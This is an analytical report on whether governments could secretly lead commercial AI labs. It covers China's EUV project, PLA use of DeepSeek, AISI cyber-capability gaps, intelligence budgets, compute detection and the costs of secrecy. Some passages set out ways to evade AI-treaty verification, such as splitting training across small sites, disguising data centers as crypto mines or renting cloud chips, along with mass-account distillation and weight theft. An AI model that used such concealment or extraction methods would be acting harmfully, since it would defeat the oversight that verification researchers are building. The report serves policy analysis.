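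The account comes mainly from two people with knowledge of the project. The team included former ASML engineers, who received identity cards in false names and used those names at work. Huawei coordinated the work of companies and institutes across the country, which involved thousands of engineers. It kept the teams apart so that few people knew what the others were doing, and it barred many of their members from going home during the working week. Middlemen helped hide who was buying parts.

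The prototype came out of a six-year effort and had existed for months before anyone reported it. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, apparently unaware that a prototype was already producing the right kind of light. But the project left traces. One former ASML manager's team filed eight patents on light sources in 18 months, and an institute involved in the work advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers.

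The secret project was far behind ASML. Its machine had not yet made a working chip, and it was much larger and cruder than ASML's. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML had built its first prototype in 2001, 24 years before China's. China was using an approach that ASML had already proved, with help from former ASML employees and parts from old ASML machines.

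The lithography project shows that China can keep thousands of engineers working for years without outsiders learning how far they have got. It is weaker evidence that China could hide a lead in AI, because a lithography prototype fits in one factory hall, while a frontier model needs a large supply of advanced chips. China was building the machine to obtain those chips.

### What the Chinese military buys

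Researchers have learned most about the PLA's use of AI from its public procurement notices.

| Source | Documents | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | Thousands of PLA requests for proposals | 2023 and 2024 | The PLA wanted AI for every domain of warfare |
| Reuters, in the Taipei Times | PLA tenders that its reporters saw | 2025 | A dozen pointed to DeepSeek, one to Qwen |
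| Jamestown Foundation | Notices on a PLA procurement platform | Six months to October 2025 | Dozens called for tools based on DeepSeek |
| ETO | PLA procurement documents | About three years, to 2026 | Requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others |

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines PLA requests for command, intelligence, cyber and targeting systems. The requests show what units wanted, which may be more than they got. The sample ends just before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, so it cannot show how the PLA reacted to DeepSeek.

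Taipei Times (2025), which carried the Reuters figures, reported that procurement notices involving DeepSeek had accelerated during the year. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found more such notices over a shorter period, presumably because it searched more documents. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle running on DeepSeek that February. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from a project of the same Georgetown center, notes that many of the models the PLA asked for, including DeepSeek's, had been trained on American-designed chips. It argues for tighter limits on such chips, but its procurement evidence agrees with the other studies.

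A secret program would not appear in any of these sources, because it would not advertise on a public website. The sources show what ordinary units and their suppliers use, and a few dozen notices are a tiny part of what a large army buys. Even if a secret military model existed, units would still have reason to use DeepSeek's models, which are free to download and which a unit can run on its own closed network without telling the company.

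### The measured gap with the United States

If the PLA relies on Chinese companies, its models are probably about as good as theirs. The best recent measurement of those companies' models for an intelligence agency's purposes is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the most similar American models.

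| Chinese model | Test | Nearest American match | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones, a simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

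AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The Chinese models did worse at long attacks on simulated networks than at separate tasks, although AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

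Estimates for other kinds of work are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other groups' data to put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months in December 2025, and Epoch AI's average for 2026 is four months. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that one overall ranking placed GLM-5.2 alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was two months old. A single ranking can easily overstate a model's ability, but all of these figures suggest a gap of less than a year.

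AISI matched GLM-5.2 with models that all came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will make the same jump.

The Chinese models are also cheaper than Claude. At listed prices, one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An agency that could tolerate failed attempts could make about 70 with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts would help only if nobody noticed the failures and they happened at random, rather than at the same step every time.

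### Whether the state needs its own model

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work. If the state wants an unreleased model from DeepSeek or Alibaba, it can probably get one without a public dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Since the company would already have the computers and researchers, a separate state program would make sense mainly for work the state wanted to hide from the companies or for data it would not show them.

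Export controls make a separate state program harder to supply with chips. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, and in 2022 it broadly restricted sales of advanced chip technology to the country. Reuters' sources said that the restrictions had slowed China's progress and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. While chips are scarce, a secret laboratory would take them from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the state would weaken its best developers to build a rival to them. It might accept that if it thought the companies were leaking information, or if it decided that one concentrated effort would do better than several competing ones.

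Copying can partly make up for a lack of chips. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, which saves much of the research and computing that the original needed. According to Axios, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot in February 2026 of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with Claude for distillation. The technique requires access to the original model, so it can bring a developer close to the best released models but reveals little about models that a lab keeps to itself. It may also partly explain why Chinese models stay a few months behind, since copying can begin only after an American model is released. A developer that adds good research of its own could still move ahead in particular areas.

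Stealing a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, would have a larger effect. The thief would get the finished model, even if its maker had never released it. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than to train it. The stolen model would give the state no lead over the lab, and the state would fall behind again when the lab trained its next one, unless the state kept stealing or learned how the model was made.

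China has the means to try to steal model weights. Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 that China used "extensive espionage programmes" to obtain Western technology, and ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets. A successful theft might never become public, since the thief would have reason to hide it and the victim might not know.

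### How likely a hidden lead is

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, told Axios it was quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good", and that it was arrogant to assume American models were best. The EUV project supports his warning, because thousands of people worked on it and outside experts still misjudged China's progress. The government can also call on companies' unreleased models, and none of this would appear in procurement notices.

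To lead the American labs, a secret Chinese program would first have to improve on China's best public models by four to seven months just to match the models that American companies sell, and then by several more months to match the ones they keep internally. It would have to do this with fewer advanced chips while competing with DeepSeek and Alibaba for researchers. The known state efforts show no sign of such an advantage. PLA researchers adapted a small Llama model, and a leading state laboratory built on Qwen.

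China's hidden projects also did not aim for a secret lead in AI. OceanLight's operators kept it out of a ranking but let its users publish, and the EUV team was trying to match a machine that had been on the market for years.

China is therefore unlikely to have a hidden lead in general models. There is much less evidence than for the NSA, though, because no budget has leaked and no officials have explained what they buy. It is more plausible that the state has a model a few months better than the Chinese models anyone can download, either from a company's unreleased work or by theft. Such a model would be close to the best American models on sale, but foreign testers would still report a gap of four to seven months because they compare public models.

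## What the past leads had in common, and whether frontier AI allows the same

The two longest leads in the seven cases were in public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis, and both began in the early 1970s. In the table below, "outside field" means the people who could have reached the same result without seeing the secret work.

| Case | Team | Cost and equipment | Outside field | Lead time | Use made of it |
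|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCHQ's public-key cryptography | Three main discoverers | Staff time, no special equipment | A handful of academics | 3 years 4 months for the factoring scheme, 6 years or more for the idea | None known |
| Differential cryptanalysis | Unknown numbers at the NSA and IBM | Unknown, probably mostly staff time | Few academics | About 16 years | Strengthening DES, perhaps codebreaking |
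| The Equation Group's tools | Unknown | Many years of engineering | Security companies, criminals, rival states | Roughly 1 to 4 years, for flaws with usable dates | Spying, with about 500 known victims |
| The NSA's quantum program | Unknown | Part of a $79.7 million program, with specialised laboratories | Well-funded laboratories in several countries | None known | None known |
| AI that agencies built | Agency staff and partners, and in Israel reservists from technology companies | Large computers and intercepted data | Large, but without the data | Unknown | Picking out suspects' phones, interpreting spoken Arabic |
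| The NSA's use of Mythos | NSA staff and about six Anthropic engineers | A model that Anthropic trained | A few frontier labs | None over Anthropic | Testing American networks, studying foreign ones |
| China's EUV machine | Thousands of engineers | Six years of work and a factory hall of equipment | ASML | None, with a prototype 24 years after ASML's | No working chips yet |

Both long leads came from ideas that took few resources to find, at a time when few outsiders were looking. Because the two conditions occurred together, the table can't show which mattered more, but the later history of codebreaking helps separate them. Linear cryptanalysis, like differential cryptanalysis, depended more on a good idea than on special equipment. But by 1993 researchers in many countries were studying DES, and one of them, at Mitsubishi Electric, found the method. There is no sign that the NSA had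 it first. The number of outsiders had grown much more than the resources needed to find such an idea, so the small number of outsiders was probably the more important condition for the earlier leads.

A state can lead in a technology even when it is expensive to develop. The United States built the first atomic bombs without private rivals because the Manhattan Project needed enormous factories, and no company would spend so much on something it could not sell. Frontier AI is also expensive, but companies can sell it, so customers and investors pay for the labs' computers. An agency trying to overtake the labs would be competing with organizations that can outspend it.

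A state agency would find it harder to gain a lead in AI than to keep one. A lead would also be easier to keep than a stock of zero-days, because an agency can run a model on its own computers for years without giving anyone a copy, while the Equation Group risked losing an exploit each time it sent one to a target.

### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. US intelligence budgets for fiscal 2026 total $109 billion, or about 15% of that. This includes $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies (ExecutiveGov, *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*), and $30.9 billion for the Military Intelligence Program (ExecutiveGov, *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence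 Program Budget*).

Neither total is spent only on AI. The companies also build warehouses and ordinary data centers, while the agencies pay for satellites, salaries and informants. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI alone had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is nearly two-thirds of the National Intelligence Program's budget.

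The intelligence budget could still conceal a large AI program, because the government publishes only the totals. Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for the National Intelligence Program in 2025, and ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) rules out releasing any further classified figures. The appropriation rose to $78.1 billion in 2026. The government requested $81.9 billion for 2027, an increase of less than 5%, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026).

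The Pentagon asked for $50 billion for military intelligence for 2027, $19 billion more than Congress appropriated for 2026, and said only that the amount matched its priorities. The increase could pay for several large AI computers, but also for drones, satellites or almost anything else in military intelligence. Congress had also given the department less than it asked for in each of the previous two years.

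### Computing power

Until recently, governments owned the largest known computers suitable for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) has data on about 500 such machines from 2019 to 2025. In June 2023 the most powerful was Frontier, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A year later it was one of Meta's. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which was almost 14 times as fast as Frontier. Colossus cost about $7 billion, while Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines, cost $600 million each.

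Governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 15% in 2025. The computing power of the fastest company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 each year, while that of the fastest public machines grew by a factor of 1.9. If both rates continued, the ratio of the fastest company machines' power to that of the fastest public ones would double every two years.

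The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power and come from public sources, so a classified machine would probably not appear. But Pilz and colleagues think they missed more company machines than public-sector ones, because governments usually announce theirs. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* separately estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, leaving 29% for all other companies, universities and governments.

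The US government is building more AI supercomputers, mainly at the Department of Energy's laboratories. The chip counts in the table come from Pilz and colleagues, TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. The department's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) describes the Los Alamos plans.

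| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | About 38,000, from AMD | Running since 2022 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Just over 4,000, from AMD | Opened to scientists in November 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Delivery expected in 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Announced |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Planned |

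Analysts compare machines with different chips by converting their speed into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. At the 8-bit precision Epoch AI uses, Lux is worth about 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI roughly estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The likely range for OpenAI is 1.25 million to 2.19 million, and even the bottom of that range is more than 100 times the computing power of Lux. AMD, which helped pay for Lux, can use about half of its computing time, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*.

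Solstice would be much more powerful, and could probably train a model that would have been among the largest in the world in 2025. But the government announced it publicly, with Nvidia and Oracle as partners, and intends it for open science as well as security work.

### Researchers

Agencies do not publish how many AI researchers they employ, so they can only be compared with the labs indirectly. Pilz and colleagues report that American companies helped develop 338 of the 476 notable AI models in Epoch AI's records, and trained 18 of the 25 largest. They also cite an estimate that universities' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. There are now few places outside companies where someone can learn to train a very large model.

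The agencies in the earlier cases borrowed this expertise. Unit 8200 relied on reservists from technology companies, and the NSA relied on Anthropic's engineers. An agency that wanted its own frontier team would have to hire such people away. The labs offer leading researchers far more than US government pay scales allow, along with the largest computers to work with. But a determined government can get around its pay scales, as China did for its lithography project, or work through contractors.

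Researchers disappearing from public work used to be a good clue to a secret project. Scott Aaronson doubted that the NSA was far ahead in quantum computing partly because the best experimentalists were still in their usual jobs. Such disappearances are harder to identify in AI, because researchers who join a commercial lab also publish less. Colleagues would still know when someone left, and would probably notice if several hundred researchers went to the same unnamed employer.

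### The size of a hidden training run

The largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates as of September 2025 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is low by late-2026 standards, but it is a useful example for the calculation that follows.

1. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Delays in moving data between chips reduce this in practice. At 40% of the maximum, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.
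2. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so each chip does about 3.5 × 10^21 operations.
3. Dividing 5 × 10^26 by that number gives about 145,000 chips.

The hidden run would need between 145 MW and about 217 MW of electricity, depending on what the estimate includes. The lower figure uses verification researchers' round number of 1 kilowatt per H100. The higher one uses 1.5 kilowatts per chip, based on Colossus, which needs about 300 MW for 200,000 chips. The run would therefore need four or five times as much power as Frontier, which needs 40 MW. It would need less than a quarter as much as xAI's Colossus 2, the largest data center in operation, which Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put at about 946 MW.

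At Colossus's hardware cost of about $35,000 per chip, the machine would cost $5.1 billion, not counting the building, or 6.5% of one year's National Intelligence Program budget. An agency could use fewer chips by training for longer. A 300-day run would need only about 48,000, but the model would come out more than six months later, when the labs would have advanced further.

A single run of this size is affordable, but keeping up with the labs would be far harder. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs grow four to five times larger each year. At that rate, an equivalent run in September 2026 would take 580,000 to 720,000 H100s running for 100 days. At the same prices, these chips would cost $20 billion to $25 billion, or around a quarter to a third of the National Intelligence Program's budget. Newer chips would lower the price and power use somewhat.

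Developing a model also takes computing beyond the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training, and the rest to serve customers. In 2024, most of the research and training share went to experiments rather than final training runs. An agency has few users, so it could skip most of the computing used to serve them. Matching OpenAI's computing for research and training would still have taken the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s at the end of 2025, six times as many as the example run.

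### Whether outsiders would notice

People who study how to enforce an AI treaty have worked out how to look for secret data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well each method works on sites of different sizes.

Satellite images can reveal a large data center by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s covers only about 2,000 square metres but gives off about 10 MW of heat, which takes rows of cooling towers or large chillers to remove. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centers in satellite images. In its test, it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that level. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

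The example run would need roughly 15 to 20 times as much power as the sites that Clymer's program could reliably spot. But an image of a data center doesn't show who is using it. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325. An agency could build another one openly and lie about its purpose. A foreign government might detect the lie, but it would have little reason to tell the public.

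**Electricity.** The power company would notice a new data center drawing 145 MW around the clock, because most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and US officials have identified 137 of them, some as large as 500 MW, so a hidden AI site could pose as one. A government could also ask the power company to keep quiet, or generate electricity on a military base. Generators would keep the site out of the company's records, but they would need fuel deliveries and give off heat.

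An agency could try to escape both methods by spreading the work over many places. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a large training run could be split among many sites of about 5,000 chips each. Their example run would take 29 such sites, each needing 5 to 7.5 MW, which would make them too small for satellites to find reliably. Google and OpenAI have reportedly trained models across several sites already, though those sites were much larger. Chips at different sites have to exchange updates over slower links, so the agency would probably need more chips or more time. It would also need technicians at all 29 sites, and each extra site would increase the risk of a leak.

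**Chip sales.** Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for buildings, because so few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from Epoch AI, report that outsiders could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Chinese owners held about 1.1 million of the rest, and a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers held the remaining 3.4 million.

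This tracing is less exact than it sounds. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the estimates come mainly from chip makers' revenue, which the researchers divide among buyers using company statements, press reports and analysts' figures. They did not follow individual chips to a building, and they could locate data centers holding only 15% of the chips.

There are enough untraced chips to supply a secret program. The example run would use about 3% of the 4.5 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of them, leaving around a million with no known owner. They treat that million as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and it would be enough for almost seven runs like the example at once. But small companies, universities and cloud firms could own every untraced chip, so the count doesn't show that a hidden cluster exists.

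The limit is not strict either. Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that rents them out, so an agency that used a cloud company's chips would leave no gap in the figures. The estimates for China also exclude smuggled chips, and counting a chip as Chinese does not mean that the state owns it.

A witness can reveal what a building is for, which no satellite can do. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well for checking a treaty, because one informed employee can expose a site however small or well disguised it is. A secret national program would be harder to expose this way, because its staff would risk prison for talking and compartmentalization would leave many of them unsure what they were working on. Leaks can also come late, as the one about China's EUV project did, so the absence of a leak is better evidence against a ten-year-old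 program than against one that started last year.

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection, though they consider 100,000 difficult. They add that the evidence on concealment is thin and that intelligence agencies may have better detection methods than the public knows about. On this evidence, a new secret site for 145,000 chips would probably attract attention, at least from foreign governments, while the same chips might go unnoticed inside a large company's data center.

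### Renting, seizing and copying

Renting computing power would suit an agency better than building a data center, because it would avoid the chip purchases, the construction and most of the traces. The example run would take 348 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the rent would be about $700 million, less than 1% of the National Intelligence Program. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so a developer doesn't need to own a data center to train a frontier model. US agencies already buy classified computing from cloud companies.

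The cloud company would know that somebody was using 145,000 chips, though only a few employees would need to know who. The agency would also have to find that many chips free at once while the labs were competing for them. Above all, it would need researchers who could make the run succeed. Renting therefore makes a secret training run plausible, but it does not by itself put the state ahead of labs that rent many more chips.

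A government could get more by taking over companies' computers, or the companies themselves. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a possible US national project in which the government races to build advanced AI, and ask how it could absorb existing private projects. A project that absorbed the leading labs would have their models and staff, so it could begin at the frontier and perhaps move ahead by pooling their methods. It would be hard to keep secret, because thousands of employees would know that their employer had changed, and customers would notice if the companies suddenly had less computing to sell. Barnett and Scher think that governments can see each other's AI projects fairly well now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

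The cheapest method is to take a finished model, with or without the lab's consent. Like Chinese theft of model weights, this would let the state match the lab only until the lab trained a successor, except on a few tasks where the state's own data gave it an advantage.

### A secret algorithmic advance

A better training method is the only route to a lead that resembles the cases from the 1970s. Labs regularly find ways to get the same performance from less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed for language models to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months.

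An agency with a tenth of the labs' computing needs methods ten times as efficient to make up for it. That takes about 3.3 halvings of the computing required, which at eight months each comes to 27 months. The agency would therefore have to know now what the labs would find out over the next 27 months.

The table applies the same calculation to other deficits, including two measured against the 870,000 H100s that OpenAI was using for research and training at the end of 2025.

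| The agency's computing | Deficit | Lead needed if the requirement halves every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a lab's | 2 times | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 145,000 H100s, as in the example run | 6 times | 13 months | 21 months | 36 months |
| A tenth of a lab's | 10 times | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 10,000 H100s, about the size of Lux | 87 times | 32 months | 52 months | 90 months |

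If the field progresses more slowly, a longer lead is needed, because each month of lead is worth less. The estimates also assume that progress is steady and helps equally at every scale. Neither assumption is quite true, since one lucky discovery could be worth several halvings, and a method that works well on small models may achieve little on large ones. The trend may also have changed since 2023.

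A lead of 27 months has historical precedent. Both of the long leads that began in the 1970s were longer, but they were leads over a few academics. In AI, thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for the same improvements, and sometimes more than one lab has the same result before anyone publishes it, as happened with the Chinchilla scaling laws.

The lead would also have to keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. To keep up, an agency whose own computing power stayed the same would have to halve the computing it needs for a given result two extra times each year. At eight months of progress per halving, its lead would have to grow by 16 months every year.

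The NSA used to have an advantage over universities because it could read their papers without publishing its own. Frontier AI labs now keep many of their best methods secret, so an agency that reads only published research starts behind them. It might get the secret methods through espionage or by asking the labs, but that would only help it catch up.

Testing ideas in frontier AI also takes a lot of computing. Cocks could check his scheme with pencil and paper, but a researcher with a new training method has to train models with it, often at several sizes, to see whether it still works in larger ones. An agency with a tenth of a lab's computing could run only about a tenth as many experiments of the same size, so it would have to choose its ideas much better than the labs do to find the advance it needed.

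## Whether classification and compartments slow AI research

An agency with as much money and computing power as a frontier lab would still have to do its research in secret. Classification keeps the work from anyone without a security clearance. Compartmentalization also limits each cleared person to the secrets they need for their own task.

Classification and compartments could both slow research. An agency can hire only people who can get a clearance, and it has to wait for their background checks. Two groups that are not allowed to talk may each spend a year on the same problem, and a researcher has fewer colleagues who might spot a mistake. Classified networks are also cut off from the internet, so staff cannot simply download a new tool or ask its developers how it works.

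### Counting pairs of colleagues

If 1,000 researchers can all talk to each other, they can form 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2). If managers divide them into 20 sealed groups of 50, each group has 1,225 pairs, for a total of 24,500, or 95% fewer.

Splitting 1,000 researchers into groups of 50 separates about 95% of the possible pairs, but it does not eliminate 95% of the ideas, because most pairs would have little to tell each other. The loss depends on how many people have the useful knowledge. If only one of the other 999 could solve a researcher's problem, the chance that this person is in the same group is 49 in 999, or about 5%. If 20 people could solve it, the chance that at least one of them is in the group rises to about 64%. Compartments therefore do most harm when the knowledge is rare, as it often is in new research.

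Counting pairs also leaves out managers who can see several groups and pass on what one has learned. Separation may even help a little, because isolated groups are less likely to all follow the same wrong approach.

### Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each scientist to know only what their job required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where the bomb was designed, thought the work needed open discussion. He held a regular colloquium where the scientific staff heard about problems across the laboratory. Groves disliked the colloquium but let it continue.

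The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos ran calculations on punch-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them the purpose of their work, they finished nine problems in three months and invented better methods. They were working nine times as fast, but Feynman had also just taken charge of the group, and he told the story some thirty years later.

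Feynman also recalled that staff at Oak Ridge, which purified uranium for the bomb, did not know that water makes a nuclear chain reaction easier to start. They were planning to handle purified uranium in solution as if it were harmless when a visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the danger. Others on the same project knew about it, but security rules had kept them apart from the Oak Ridge staff.

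These stories show that compartments can do damage, but there was no similar laboratory without a colloquium to compare with Los Alamos, so the overall effect is unknown. Openness inside the laboratory also carried risks, as when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. Los Alamos was closed to the outside world, yet it produced a working bomb in little more than two years. A large group of scientists may therefore lose little from isolation if they can talk freely among themselves.

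### Patents kept secret in the Second World War

The best statistical evidence comes from *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022). Between 1940 and 1945, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep secret more than 11,000 patent applications on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Anyone who disclosed such an invention risked prison. At the end of November 1945, the government lifted almost all the orders at once, except those on atomic energy.

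Gross wanted to know whether secrecy reduced later invention, which he measured by how often other patents cited the secret ones. He could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones, because officials had picked out the more important inventions. Instead he used the sudden end of the program:

1. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from the first half of 1945 stayed secret for only a few months.
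2. For each year, he compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical class.
3. He then checked whether the secret patents did better as the period of secrecy got shorter.

Secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited at all than those from 1940, if their inventors were outside the government's wartime research program. Gross found no such pattern among patents that officials had considered for secrecy but did not restrict, which suggests that the secrecy itself was responsible. The difference came mostly from citations by inventions three or four years later and then faded, so other inventors had been delayed but had not permanently overlooked the ideas.

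Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogs of Du Pont, a large chemical company, for new technical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. When customers can't buy a product, its maker gets no complaints from them and no sales revenue to spend on improving it.

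However, Gross found no detectable effect on citations among companies and universities that did research for the government during the war. These contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. A secret AI program would resemble them more than it would resemble a company that the government had barred from sharing its invention, because the program would have a customer, a budget and some cleared colleagues.

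Another limit is that Gross could not count citations in patents granted during the war, because patents did not have to list them until 1947. He got similar results by tracking new technical terms, which are available for the whole period. He also found no effect on a patent's chances of becoming highly cited. The study is good evidence that secrecy slows the people it shuts out, but it provides much less evidence about those on the inside.

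### Hiring people who can get a clearance

US clearances normally require citizenship, and many researchers at American AI labs and universities come from abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied leading researchers who had papers at a major AI conference in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 37% earned their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of these people have since become citizens. But clearance investigators also look at foreign contacts and travel, so a new citizen with family in China could still face a difficult background check.

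People who are eligible for a clearance usually wait months to get one. The Government Accountability Office found that, as of early 2025, the fastest 90% of new Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days. The goal was 114 days, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) reports that contractors' staff waited 227 days in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, by the same 90% measure.

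Background checks are getting faster. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* puts the average investigation for a Top Secret clearance at 57 days, the shortest in more than a decade. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that the agency in charge is using AI to speed them up further. But the investigation is only one stage of the clearance process. ClearanceJobs breaks down a 243-day wait for contractors into 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide, so even an instant investigation would have left a wait of almost five months.

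The official figures for clearance times are also unreliable. GAO found inaccuracies in them, some caused by a calculation error. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* shows that the government's average for a Secret clearance in one quarter changed from 104 days to 92 between two official reports, neither of which mentions the revision.

An agency that hires 100 researchers a year and waits 206 days for each would have about 56 people waiting at any time. They could do unclassified work, and some could start on temporary clearances, so the agency would keep some of their time, but it would lose candidates who took another job instead of waiting. Representative Kweisi Mfume warned at a congressional hearing that engineers and scientists could wait months, or sometimes years, before they could serve, according to IANS's *US security clearances stuck in limbo*.

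### Getting commercial models onto classified networks

Researchers at commercial labs can use their company's newest models to write code and run experiments, often before those models are public. Cleared researchers may have to wait for officials to approve a model, for a company to agree to terms and for somebody to install it on an isolated network.

| Product | Available or announced | Step toward government use | Interval |
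|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Microsoft offers it for top-secret networks in May 2024, subject to approval | 14 months |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | OpenAI announces a deal for classified networks in March 2026 | 3 years 3 months |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | The Pentagon adds it to its tools for unclassified work in August 2026 | 3 years 9 months |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The NSA is reportedly using it the same month | Less than a month |

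The ChatGPT rows show how long it took to make the arrangements. By the time they were in place, the models behind ChatGPT had changed many times. *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (San Mateo Daily Journal) describes OpenAI's classified deal. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the later approval for unclassified work took months of security testing. Mythos shows that an agency can get a model quickly when the agency is eager to have it, though it is unclear whether the NSA first ran Mythos on a classified network.

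Security was only one cause of delay. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing companies to offer their models on classified networks with fewer restrictions on use, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*. Anthropic's models had reached those networks through a 2024 deal with Amazon and the software company Palantir, which supplied the secure systems (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*).

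The pace had picked up by May 1, 2026, when the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). Breaking Defense (2026) then counted eight companies approved for both secret networks and the most highly classified ones.

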